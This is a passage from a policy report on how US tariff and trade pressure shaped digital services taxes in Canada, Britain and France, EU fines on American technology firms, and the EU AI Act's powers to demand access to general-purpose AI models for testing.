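The talks resumed, but Canada gained very little else. The July deadline passed without a deal. On 1 August 2025 Trump raised the tariff on Canadian goods that did not qualify for duty-free treatment under the USMCA from 25% to 35%, citing fentanyl and Canadian retaliation. In October he ended the talks again, this time over a television advertisement by the province of Ontario that used Ronald Reagan's words against tariffs. The 35% tariff was imposed under IEEPA, so the Supreme Court's ruling in February 2026 ended it, but Trump continued to threaten Canada with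 tariffs. In August 2026 he paused 50% tariffs on about $20 billion of imports from Canada hours before they were due to begin, after the two sides reached a provisional deal, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Delays 50% Canada Tariffs on $20Billion of Imports* (2026).

Carney said at the time that he had always expected the tax to be part of a final deal. If so, he gave it up earlier and for less than he had planned. His defenders can argue that without the withdrawal there would have been no talks, and that Canada might have faced a new tariff within the week. Nobody can test that, but the later disputes show that dropping the tax did not protect Canada from other demands.

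### How Britain's tax survived 2025

Britain charges a 2% tax on the revenue that search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. The tax applies only to companies with more than £500 million in worldwide revenue from these services and more than £25 million from users in Britain (Kirkwood, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, 2026).

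Britain came close to bargaining over its digital services tax in the spring of 2025. Officials looked for ways to ease the tax for American companies without reducing the total it raised, according to City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move*. In the tariff deal of May 2025, Britain made other concessions, including a quota for American beef, and kept the tax unchanged. This made it harder for Washington to argue afterwards that Britain had to give up the tax to get lower tariffs.

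Chancellor Rachel Reeves kept the tax again in her Budget of 26 November 2025. City AM's *Big Tech pays up as Reeves keeps digital tax* reported that a Treasury review published alongside the Budget found "some evidence" that the tax had raised consumer prices, but concluded that it should stay until a global alternative existed. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's fiscal watchdog, expected annual receipts to rise from £800 million to £1.4 billion by 2030/31, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Digital Services Tax Revenue in UK to Hit £1.4 Billion by 2031* (2025). The Treasury calls the tax temporary, but its promise to repeal it when a global agreement arrives commits Britain to little while Pillar One is stalled.

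### The Technology Prosperity Deal

The US government's main retaliation against Britain targeted the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum of understanding on AI, quantum computing and civil nuclear energy. Trump and Prime Minister Keir Starmer signed it on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit.

The memorandum's AI section is mostly about building and selling the technology. The two governments agreed to work on "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", build AI infrastructure, help researchers get computing power, and promote exports of chips, data centres and models, according to Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption*. They also planned to combine their expertise in "metrology and evaluations", the measurement and testing of AI systems. They intend to develop the partnership between their testing institutes, AISI and CAISI, through shared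 measurement methods, research on the most advanced models and staff exchanges. They did not promise AISI access to any company's models, so the voluntary arrangements with developers never depended on the deal.

American companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain at the same time, including £22 billion from Microsoft and £5 billion from Google. Nvidia, OpenAI and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, also took part. These announcements were statements of intent and were not part of the governments' agreement.

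The memorandum would "become operative" only alongside "substantive progress" on the wider trade deal from May (Fattahi, 2025, *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*). Washington could therefore hold back the technology agreement over other trade issues, such as beef.

### The pause of December 2025

Washington paused its technology deal with Britain in the second week of December 2025, about a fortnight after the Budget. British officials confirmed the pause after the press reported it. The White House did not respond to questions, so the reasons come from officials who spoke to journalists, and their accounts differ in emphasis. American officials were frustrated by Britain's online safety rules, digital services tax and food restrictions, according to a New York Times report summarised by Reuters in *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (Free Malaysia Today). *US pauses ‘historic’ technology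 agreement with UK over trade concerns* (Washington Examiner, 2025) gives more weight to food safety and to rules on agricultural and industrial goods.

The timing suggests that the Budget decision contributed to the pause, but the tax was one of several grievances. Food standards may have mattered as much. Britain bans chlorinated poultry and hormone-treated beef, and American farmers have wanted access to that market for years. Scrapping the tax might therefore not have ended the pause.

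The grievance in the British dispute that came closest to a complaint about AI regulation in 2025 concerned online safety. The Online Safety Act lets the British regulator fine a platform up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and in early December 2025 British ministers proposed restrictions on chatbots. Fattahi writes that American officials were reportedly concerned about how the Act and the proposals would affect American AI companies. The proposals addressed harmful content and did not require anyone to hand over a model for testing.

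British ministers said digital regulation and tax were not up for negotiation. "We'll stand our ground," one official told the Financial Times, according to City AM.

### What became of the deal in 2026

The governments resumed talks on the deal in February 2026, but Kirkwood described its revival in October as only partial, with the tax and online safety still unresolved. British ministers still valued the deal. In June the business secretary, Peter Kyle, proposed a similar technology partnership between Britain and the EU (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*).

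Some of the investments did collapse. OpenAI pulled out of its British project in April, and in October Microsoft reportedly ended its contract for a supercomputer that the British company Nscale planned to build in Loughton, Essex. Microsoft's reason seems to have been domestic, since delays in connecting to the electricity grid threatened the project, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026). In December 2025 Fattahi had listed the supercomputer among the projects that the pause might not affect, because it rested on a separate commercial contract. The lost investments are therefore poor evidence of American retaliation. Companies also had their own reasons to build in Britain or not, regardless of the memorandum.

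Model testing continued. Within days of the pause, Fattahi judged that it had not ended cooperation on AI safety but had removed the structure meant to deepen it. Later events fit that judgement. AISI was still evaluating an OpenAI model in July 2026, and neither government linked AISI's brief loss of access to new models that September to the tax. It is harder to judge how much the institutes would have done together under a working agreement, because staff exchanges and shared methods that never happened leave little public record.

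### The threats of 2026

In April, Trump returned to tariffs, threatening a "big tariff on the UK" unless it dropped its digital services tax (Lacey 2026, *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*). In mid-June, before a G7 summit in France, he said he would put a 100% tariff on French wine and champagne unless President Emmanuel Macron scrapped France's 3% digital tax. Macron's office had said a week earlier that the two countries had settled the matter, but an American official called that "not accurate" (Tolomia 2026, *Trump threatens France with 100% wine tariffs*).

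Macron refused, but his government had already shown some caution. The National Assembly voted in October 2025 to double the tax to 6%, and ministers blocked the increase, according to Fox Business' *Trump threatens 100% tariff on French wines over digital services tax*. The deputies had also faced pressure from industry, so fear of Washington may be only part of the explanation.

On 26 June Trump widened the threat to all goods from any country that "imposes such a Tax", and said the tariff would override existing trade deals. The day before, EU countries had met his deadline for cutting their own tariffs under a deal that capped most American tariffs on their exports at 15%, according to Chiacu and Lawder's *Trump threatens 100% tariff on any country that imposes digital services tax*. A European Commission spokesperson promised to respond "swiftly and decisively". The claim about trade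 deals probably worried European governments more than the wider threat did. A country has less reason to make concessions if the president says he can set aside what it gets in return.

ABC News' *Trump threatens 100% tax on European imports* (2026) noted that it was unclear how Trump could carry out the threat. The Supreme Court had ruled out his fastest method four months earlier. TaxProf Blog (2026) suggested that he probably posted the threat for publicity. It was also unclear which countries he meant, because he had complained about countries that were about to introduce a tax, while Britain and France had collected theirs for years.

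In August, the administration renewed its pressure on Britain and warned that the 100% tariff threat was "not a bluff". Andy Burnham's new government then signalled that it was willing to reconsider the tax, according to *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026). But Kirkwood cites a Politico report that Britain would replace the tax with a global solution once one was in place, which was already the Treasury's position.

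In September, campaigners urged Burnham to keep the tax and extend it to AI companies (Tax Justice UK, *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax*, 2026). Extending it would bring AI developers directly into a tax dispute that has so far been about search, social media and shopping.

By late October the 100% tariff was still only a threat, and by November USTR had opened no new Section 301 investigation of a European digital tax. Despite the threat, António Costa, the president of the European Council, proposed a 3% levy for the whole EU in November. France supported the idea and Ireland opposed it (The Irish Times, *EU digital levy would be bad for Ireland*, 2026). The US State Department said it rejected any EU-wide tax of this kind (Kitson, *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*, 2026). Ireland hosts the European headquarters of many American technology companies.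 New sources of EU revenue need the agreement of every member state, so Washington may not need to persuade the whole EU if a member such as Ireland blocks the levy for its own reasons.

### What each country stood to lose

The two taxes were worth about the same. Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer estimated in 2023 that the Canadian tax would raise C$7.2 billion over five years. That averages C$1.44 billion a year, which is close to Britain's £800 million when both are converted to American dollars. The trade at risk was very different, according to official American figures for goods imports in 2024.

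| | Canada | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue from the tax | about $1.05 billion | about $1.05 billion |
| Goods sold to the United States, 2024 | $412.7 billion | $68.1 billion |
| Duty from a 10% tariff on all of them | $41.3 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Tariff rate at which the duty equals the tax revenue | about 0.25% | about 1.5% |

Canada had roughly $390 of exports at risk for every dollar of digital services tax revenue, and Britain had about $65. A new American tariff of 0.25% on all Canadian goods would have raised as much money as Canada's tax.

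These sums overstate the threats, since tariffs rarely cover all goods. The 35% rate of August 2025 exempted Canadian goods that qualified under the USMCA, as most did. If the rate applied to a tenth of Canada's exports, or about $41 billion, the duty would still be about $14 billion, nearly fourteen times the revenue from the digital services tax. American importers pay the duty but share the cost with Canadian exporters and American customers in proportions that vary by product.

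A 100% tariff on all US imports from Britain would nominally raise $68 billion, about 65 times the revenue from Britain's digital services tax. Actual revenue would be lower because most of the trade would stop. British business groups warned in June 2026 that the dispute could cost manufacturers billions (Koopman, 2026, *UK firms ‘bracing for change’ as Trump revives tariff threat*).

The threat to French wine was much smaller in proportion. France raises about $700 million a year from its tax and sold €1.9 billion of wine to the United States in 2025, so a 100% duty on that wine would equal about three times the tax revenue. The duty would hurt winemakers, but a French president can resist that threat more easily than a Canadian prime minister can resist the threat of a tariff on the whole economy.

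### Why Canada gave way and Britain did not

Canada's dependence on the American market is probably the most important reason it dropped its tax and Britain did not. About three-quarters of Canada's goods exports went to the United States in 2024, compared with roughly a sixth of Britain's. But dependence cannot be the only reason, because Britain kept its tax in 2026 despite a threat that was, on paper, far heavier than the one Canada had faced in 2025.

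The threats also differed in how quickly Trump could act on them. In June 2025 he was using IEEPA to set tariffs by order, and Canada had good reason to believe that he could impose a new one within seven days. He no longer had that power when he threatened Britain with a 100% tariff a year later, so British ministers could offer a discussion and wait. In 2025, while IEEPA was still available, the United States used the technology deal against Britain instead, and the harm from losing that deal was uncertain and mostly in the future.

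Timing worked against Canada in another way. It had not yet collected any money from the tax, so cancelling it meant giving up only forecast revenue, and the payment date gave Trump a natural deadline. Britain had five years of receipts by the end of 2025. A chancellor who scrapped the tax would have had to replace £800 million a year and explain to voters a tax cut for Google and Amazon.

Britain had also secured its main tariff deal before the pressure peaked. Canada was still seeking relief from tariffs on steel, aluminium and cars, so Trump could hurt it by refusing to negotiate.

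### From taxes to AI testing

A law that required AI developers to submit models for testing would be new, like Canada's tax and unlike Britain's, and that difference seems to have mattered most. The US government would have its best chance to stop the law just before the first obligation fell due. Britain's experience suggests that a rule becomes easier to defend once it has been in force for some years. A government could reduce the risk by starting with a duty that closely matched what developers already do voluntarily, so that the first deadline changed little in practice.

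A finance ministry has a strong interest in keeping a digital services tax because it raises revenue. A testing law, by contrast, costs the state money and has to rely on security officials and the public for support. A trade minister who has to give something up may therefore find the testing law easier to concede.

Washington's position on digital taxes is unusually firm. Democratic and Republican administrations have opposed them for years, USTR has made formal findings against several of them, and the affected companies want them removed. This is less true of safety testing, which the American government carries out itself and which developers say benefits them. The tax cases are therefore a better guide to the methods Washington might use against a testing law than to how hard it would fight one.

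Washington paused a memorandum with Britain that included cooperation between AISI and CAISI over disputes unrelated to testing. Any country with a testing institute could likewise avoid passing an AI law and still have its AI cooperation held up over food or tax. This weakens the argument that keeping testing voluntary will protect the relationship with Washington.

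## European fines on American technology companies and the Section 301 threat

The European Union took a bigger risk than Canada or Britain by fining American technology companies several times after Trump had threatened to retaliate. By early December 2026, he had not imposed the promised tariff. Although the fines concerned competition and online content rather than AI testing, they are the best evidence of how Washington reacts when regulators in a large market enforce a technology law against American companies.

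### What the two sides agreed in August 2025

Trump and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, reached a trade deal in July 2025, and the two sides published the details in a joint statement on 21 August. The United States capped its tariffs on most European goods at 15%. The EU offered to abolish its tariffs on American industrial goods and said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

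On digital rules, the two sides promised only "to address unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU also confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which would make large online services pay telecoms companies for the traffic they generate. PYMNTS's *EU Tech Regs Survive, For Now, in Trade Agreement With US* (2025) pointed out that the statement does not mention changing the Digital Services Act or the DMA, although American negotiators had pressed hard for changes to both. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said the laws had been "kept out of the trade talks".

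The US and the EU did not define "unjustified" in their trade deal. Brussels Signal (2025) noted at the time that American officials could later use the term to challenge other European laws, including the AI Act. In December 2025, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that the deal contained "language about no discrimination against US digital actors", according to Bloomberg's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025). He was treating a vague shared commitment as a European promise, so he could describe later fines as a breach of the deal. Any government that signs similar wording to end a tariff dispute risks having the US describe its future AI laws as a breach too.

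Trump made his threat of tariffs and chip restrictions against countries with digital rules four days after the joint statement on the deal. Euronews (2025) reported that European officials had treated his earlier threats as negotiating tactics, but that this one alarmed them more because the negotiations were supposed to be over.

### A fine delayed by a few days

The Commission hesitated once, in September 2025, over an antitrust fine against Google. It had told the company on a Friday that Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, would announce the fine the following Monday, but she did not, according to Insurance Journal (2025). At the time, the EU was waiting for Washington to cut its tariff on European cars from 27.5% to 15%. The Hill, citing Reuters, reported that Šefčovič had caused the delay by questioning the decision.

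The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion later the same week, and the United States still cut the car tariff that month. The delay is a well-documented but very mild case of regulatory chill, since officials held back a finished decision while they waited for a trade concession.

Trump responded on 5 September by threatening a Section 301 investigation (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). He did not follow through, but in November his officials offered relief from American steel and aluminium tariffs if the EU loosened its digital rules. A European official told Euronews that metals and digital rules were separate matters. The metals tariffs were still in force the following April. They may be the clearest penalty the EU has faced for keeping its laws, though Washington might have kept the tariffs anyway.

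### X, Mistral AI and five visa bans

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. It found that X had misled users by selling blue check marks that once showed a verified identity, had kept an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and had obstructed researchers seeking access to public data. The last breach resembles an AI company refusing to let outsiders test its models, because X had a legal duty to let outsiders study its service. American officials mostly ignored these details and attacked the whole decision as censorship.

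USTR responded in a social media post on 16 December, accusing the EU of "discriminatory and harassing lawsuits, taxes, fines, and directives". It named nine companies that it said had enjoyed free access to the American market: Accenture, Amadeus, Capgemini, DHL, Mistral AI, Publicis, SAP, Siemens and Spotify. USTR wrote that American law allowed "fees or restrictions on foreign services" if the EU persisted. An anonymous source cited in Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* said officials were also preparing a Section 301 investigation.

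This threat was better targeted than a general tariff. The companies sell services, which tariffs on goods do not cover, and several have close ties to their national governments. Mistral, a French company, is one of the few European developers of large AI models. Restricting its American business would hurt an industry that European leaders badly want to build, though it would not protect X from a fine. USTR also extended the warning to "other countries that pursue an EU-style strategy", so a middle power with its own AI companies must consider the same risk. As of early December 2026, the United States had not imposed the threatened fees and restrictions.

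On 23 December, a week after the post, the State Department retaliated by barring five Europeans from the United States. The best known was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had overseen the Digital Services Act and been responsible for the AI Act when the Commission proposed it. The others ran organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation: Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of the German group HateAid. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of organising efforts to make American platforms suppress opinions. The Commission condemned the bans. Ahmed, who is British but lives legally in the United States, sued, and a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

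The dispute over the bans was about speech, and none of the five people banned had tested AI models for a government. But the State Department can impose a visa ban quickly and easily, without an investigation, a hearing or a finding of harm to American commerce, and the ban affects a person rather than an economy. Staff at a testing body would have some reason to worry about a ban, because their work and future careers often depend on contact with companies in California.

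### The Google fine of July 2026

In April 2026, after months of American pressure, the EU agreed to open a "digital dialogue" with Washington. Šefčovič said he was ready to discuss the rules but could not "wipe out" any of them (Corlin and Tadeo, 2026, *We are ready to discuss digital rules with the US*). Greer said the two sides were discussing the DMA "really for the first time ever".

On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million in two decisions under the DMA. The first, for €460 million, concerned Google Search, which displayed Google's own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results more prominently than competitors' results. The second, for €430 million, concerned Google Play, where Google stopped app developers from freely telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Google had 60 days to comply or risk further penalties of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover, according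 to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026).

The fine, about $1 billion, was a quarter of one percent of the $403 billion in revenue that Google's parent, Alphabet, had in 2025. The DMA would have allowed a fine of up to 10%. Google objected more to the changes it would have to make. PPC Land's *Google weighs appeal, says 890 million euro EU fine kills search* (2026) reported that Google said it would have to remove live prices and availability for hotels, flights and restaurants from European search results, and that it was considering an appeal.

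Greer responded the same day. In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), he complained about the fine but made a more serious accusation about two other recent DMA decisions, in which the Commission ordered Google to share search data with competing search engines and to open Android, its mobile operating system, to rival AI services. He said these decisions amounted to "de facto forced technology transfer and intellectual property theft".

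This accusation bears more directly on AI testing than anything else American officials said in the dispute. A law that required a developer to hand over an unprotected version of its model, along with documents on its safeguards, would invite the same accusation. The cases differ, however, because the DMA orders help Google's competitors, while a testing body would keep what it learned confidential.

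Trump announced an investigation the next day, 24 July. In a social media post that he described as formal notice, he accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, said the penalties would be "entirely reversed", and predicted "a substantial TARIFF" at the earliest possible moment (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). Earlier that week, 25 members of Congress had written to him to ask for a Section 301 case. The Commission replied that it welcomed talks but would preserve its regulatory "autonomy" (Corlin and Ruffino, 2026, *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine*).

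### What became of the investigation

USTR appears never to have opened the investigation Trump announced. A social media post cannot start a Section 301 case, and the formal steps were still pending on 27 July, according to TrendForce's *Google Fined €890 Million by the EU*. None of the Section 301 investigations the administration had opened by November concerns the DMA or European fines. The case therefore has no official scope, and there has been no hearing or finding.

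TTNews' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine* explained that a new investigation would take months, but that Trump could more quickly revive a dormant first-term case on European digital services taxes. The tax case would have been an awkward basis for tariffs in a dispute over competition law. By early December, he had not imposed a tariff over the fines by either route.

He may have held back because a new tariff would endanger a trade deal he values, or because the digital dialogue was making progress. USTR was also busy with its cases on forced labour and excess capacity, and American importers had already gone to court over the forced-labour tariffs. The threat may also have been more useful to him while it was still pending, because each time EU officials prepare a decision, they have to consider that a fine might bring the promised tariff.

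The other tariffs that the United States imposed and proposed on the EU in the same months were not retaliation for the fines. The White House announced its forced-labour tariffs on the day of the Google fine, but they applied to about 60 economies and USTR had been preparing them since March. The Commission chose not to impose tariffs in return because these stayed within the 15% cap.

On 25 November 2026 USTR proposed more tariffs, this time over excess manufacturing capacity. The rate for EU goods would be 15%, and the public has until 5 January 2027 to comment, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). USTR had begun investigating that capacity four months before the Google fine, and its announcement of the findings concerns only manufacturing, not digital rules. The proposal also covers Bangladesh, Cambodia and 11 other economies, according to Euronews'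 *US proposes new tariffs on 14 major trading partners, the EU included* (2026), and most of them have no law like the DMA.

An indirect link is still possible because USTR could offer a lower tariff rate in return for concessions on technology, as its officials had already tried with steel. The Commission rejected the claim of overcapacity and told Washington to respect the 15% cap, according to Gaveas's *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ* (2026). The European Parliament had also secured safeguard clauses in case the United States broke the deal.

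### Did the pressure slow European enforcement?

Whether the threats worked depends on what the Commission would have done without them. The Commission has repealed neither law, and it found the DMA "fit for purpose" in its first formal review of the act in April 2026. It continued to fine companies and has not withdrawn the July decisions, though Trump said it would. Google's 60 days ended on 21 September. Eight days later, the company said it had appealed to the courts against the separate order on search data and Android, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*.

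The evidence of delay is stronger. The Commission opened DMA investigations of Apple, Meta and Google's parent together in March 2024. It fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million after 13 months, but took 28 months to fine Google. *Making Enforcement Negotiable?* (Küsters, 2026) cites reporting that officials had prepared a substantial fine on Google and that the commissioners held it back because of American diplomatic pressure. The Commission attributes at least part of the delay to the changes Google was proposing and testing.

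Küsters also counted official documents about the DMA over 10.5 months before Trump's inauguration and 16.5 months after it. Total output rose by 18%, from 3.44 to 4.05 documents a month. Formal enforcement decisions fell by 37%, from 1.34 to 0.85 a month, although these rates work out to about 14 decisions in each period. Records of workshops with outside groups fell from twelve to four. The database is incomplete, and Küsters accepts that a maturing law or a shortage of staff could explain the pattern.

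The evidence suggests that American pressure affected the timing of European decisions more than their substance. Delay matters less for a competition fine than it would for an AI test, because Google's conduct in 2024 was still illegal in 2026, while a test loses much of its value if a government postpones it until after the model's release.

European law makes it hard for the Commission to concede more than a delay in enforcement. It can choose which cases to pursue first, but Küsters argues that it has no right to drop a confirmed breach for reasons of trade policy. If someone could prove that it had done so, the EU's courts could annul the decision as a misuse of powers, although they demand strong evidence. A minister who personally decides whether to enforce a testing law has no such legal protection and is easier to pressure.

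### Does the Digital Markets Act discriminate?

The DMA imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control access to important online markets. By mid-2026 the Commission had designated seven: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Küsters counts six as American, all except ByteDance, which is Chinese. The number falls to five if Booking is counted as Dutch, because its main business operates from Amsterdam, though its parent company is American.

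*The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), published by ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, argues that the DMA discriminates against American companies and that USTR should investigate it if the dialogue with Brussels fails. Critics of the DMA can cite evidence beyond the nationality of the gatekeepers. In 2021 Andreas Schwab, the German politician who led the European Parliament's work on the law, told the Financial Times that it should concentrate on the five largest American companies, and perhaps China's Alibaba. The legislators also left out some kinds of service in which European companies are strong, such as music streaming.

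The Commission replies that it designates gatekeepers by size. A company normally qualifies if it has either at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a listed service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The thresholds and duties are the same for all companies, including European ones.

The Commission has the better legal argument, because the thresholds are neutral and it has applied them to a Chinese company. Schwab's remark is evidence of what one influential legislator wanted, but competition law in a concentrated market will always fall mainly on the dominant companies. The argument has achieved very little politically, and Küsters calls it "politically inert" because American officials look at who pays the fines. Neutrality would not settle a Section 301 case either, because such a case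 does not require discrimination.

### The anti-coercion instrument

The EU has a law for situations like this one. Its anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023, applies when a foreign country uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a policy. The procedure has four stages:

- The Commission examines the foreign measure, normally for up to four months.
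- The member states decide whether it is coercion, normally within eight weeks. This takes a qualified majority, at least 15 of the 27 countries with 65% of the EU's population, so no single government has a veto.
- The Commission tries to end the coercion through negotiation or mediation.
- If that fails, the Commission can propose countermeasures, which national representatives vote on.

Besides imposing tariffs, the EU can respond by restricting services and investment, excluding companies from public contracts and suspending some intellectual property rights. This would let it target American technology companies, which earn a great deal from services in Europe.

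Trump's July post seems to fit the definition closely, because he threatened a tariff and said the EU's penalties would be reversed. The definition covers threats, so the EU would not have to wait for the tariff. USTR's warning to Mistral and the other companies fits too. The visa bans are a harder case, since they restrict travel rather than trade or investment.

The EU has preferred not to use the instrument. It came closest in January 2026, when Trump threatened several European countries with tariffs over Greenland and Macron called on the EU to use it, but Trump withdrew the threat within days. In July the Commission offered dialogue rather than countermeasures. The threatened tariff did not yet exist, and countermeasures might have ended a trade deal that European exporters wanted to keep. European businesses also depend on American cloud computing and AI, so restrictions on those services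 would hurt them as well as the American suppliers. Many European governments also rely on the United States for their defence, which makes it difficult to find 15 votes for countermeasures.

Even unused, the instrument gives Washington a reason for caution, because the EU's market is large enough to make countermeasures expensive for American companies. Britain, Canada or Australia could pass a similar law, but their markets are smaller, so their countermeasures would cost American companies less.

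## The European Union's legal power to examine AI models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to require a company that sells a general-purpose AI model in Europe to let officials examine it, and to fine a company that refuses. This power comes much closer to compulsory testing than the Google fine, which Washington and Brussels argued over that summer. By early December, the AI Office had sent developers formal questions, but there was no public sign that it had demanded access to a model.

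### Which models the AI Act covers

The access power applies to "general-purpose" models. Such models show "significant generality", perform a wide range of tasks competently and can be built into many other products, according to the definition reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk. The definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, but lawyers disagree about how much that exception covers.

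Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A foreign developer must also appoint a representative in Europe whom the Commission can contact.

The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The AI Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can spread widely through the products built on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Since nobody can measure this risk directly, the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy, and presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations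 (basic arithmetic steps). One chip performing 400 trillion operations a second would need about 800 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips would need about a month.

A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers dangerous. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the one in California's frontier model law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, concludes that EU law covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any current US state law.

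Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Requiring developers to reduce harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights would probably revive the American complaint about censorship.

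### From a request for documents to a recall

The Commission's powers start with Article 91, which lets it ask a developer for the documents that the law requires and any other information it needs to judge compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this the foundation of the system, because the AI Office cannot otherwise tell whether a company is complying. If a company ignores the first request, the Commission can send a second, and the company can be fined if it ignores that one too.

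Article 92 contains the access power itself. The AI Office may evaluate a model in two situations, after consulting a board of national representatives:

- It wants to check whether the developer is complying, and the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient.
- It wants to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts.

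For either purpose, the Commission can request access to a model through an API, the interface software developers use to send it questions, or by other technical means, "including source code". The request must state its legal basis, the reasons for it, the deadline and the fine for refusal, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. The Commission can also appoint outside experts to examine the model.

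The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July 2026, sets detailed rules on the extent of access. Access may cover model weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. It may include everything the developer's own employees have, and the developer may not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation. These rules largely prevent a company from meeting its legal duty by providing only an ordinary customer account. A request could also cover the unprotected model versions that OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily given British testers, even if the law does not name them.

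The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could read the test questions and train its next model to pass them. But without logs, the developer would find it harder to tell whether an evaluator had copied something valuable. The rules partly address this risk by requiring outside experts to keep information confidential and maintain security protocols, and by requiring the Commission to consider any contracts the experts have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

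Weights are the most sensitive item on the list, and the one that fits Trump's February 2025 complaint about foreign rules that endanger American intellectual property. Article 92 mentions source code but not weights, so a developer asked for weights might argue in court that the Commission had exceeded its legal powers. The new rules also require access to be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, which should make demands for weights unusual when API access would be enough.

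Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can order a company to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but a withdrawal doesn't require such an evaluation and only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The company can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. In an emergency, the July rules let the Commission issue a temporary order keeping a model off the European market if it finds at first sight that the developer has broken the law and serious damage could follow.

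Article 101 sets fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company for refusing access or giving misleading answers, as well as for building an unsafe model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For Google's parent company, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $12 billion, roughly twelve times the DMA fine that led Trump to threaten a tariff. Before imposing any fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

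### What the 2026 amendments delayed

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission's investigative powers did not begin until a year later. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from the Scientific Panel in the meantime.

Shortly before the year was up, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law in force since 27 July 2026. It mainly delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, meaning AI used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit and medical devices.

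| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers over those models, including access and fines | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Most high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images | None | 2 December 2026 |

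The EU also softened a duty already in force, so companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it. But according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role. It now supervises AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, as well as those inside the largest online platforms and search engines, and many of these companies are American.

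### American objections to the code of practice

The AI Act states the duties for general-purpose models in broad terms, so the Commission asked independent experts to write a code of practice explaining how a developer could meet them. Drafting began in September 2024, with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that declines must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

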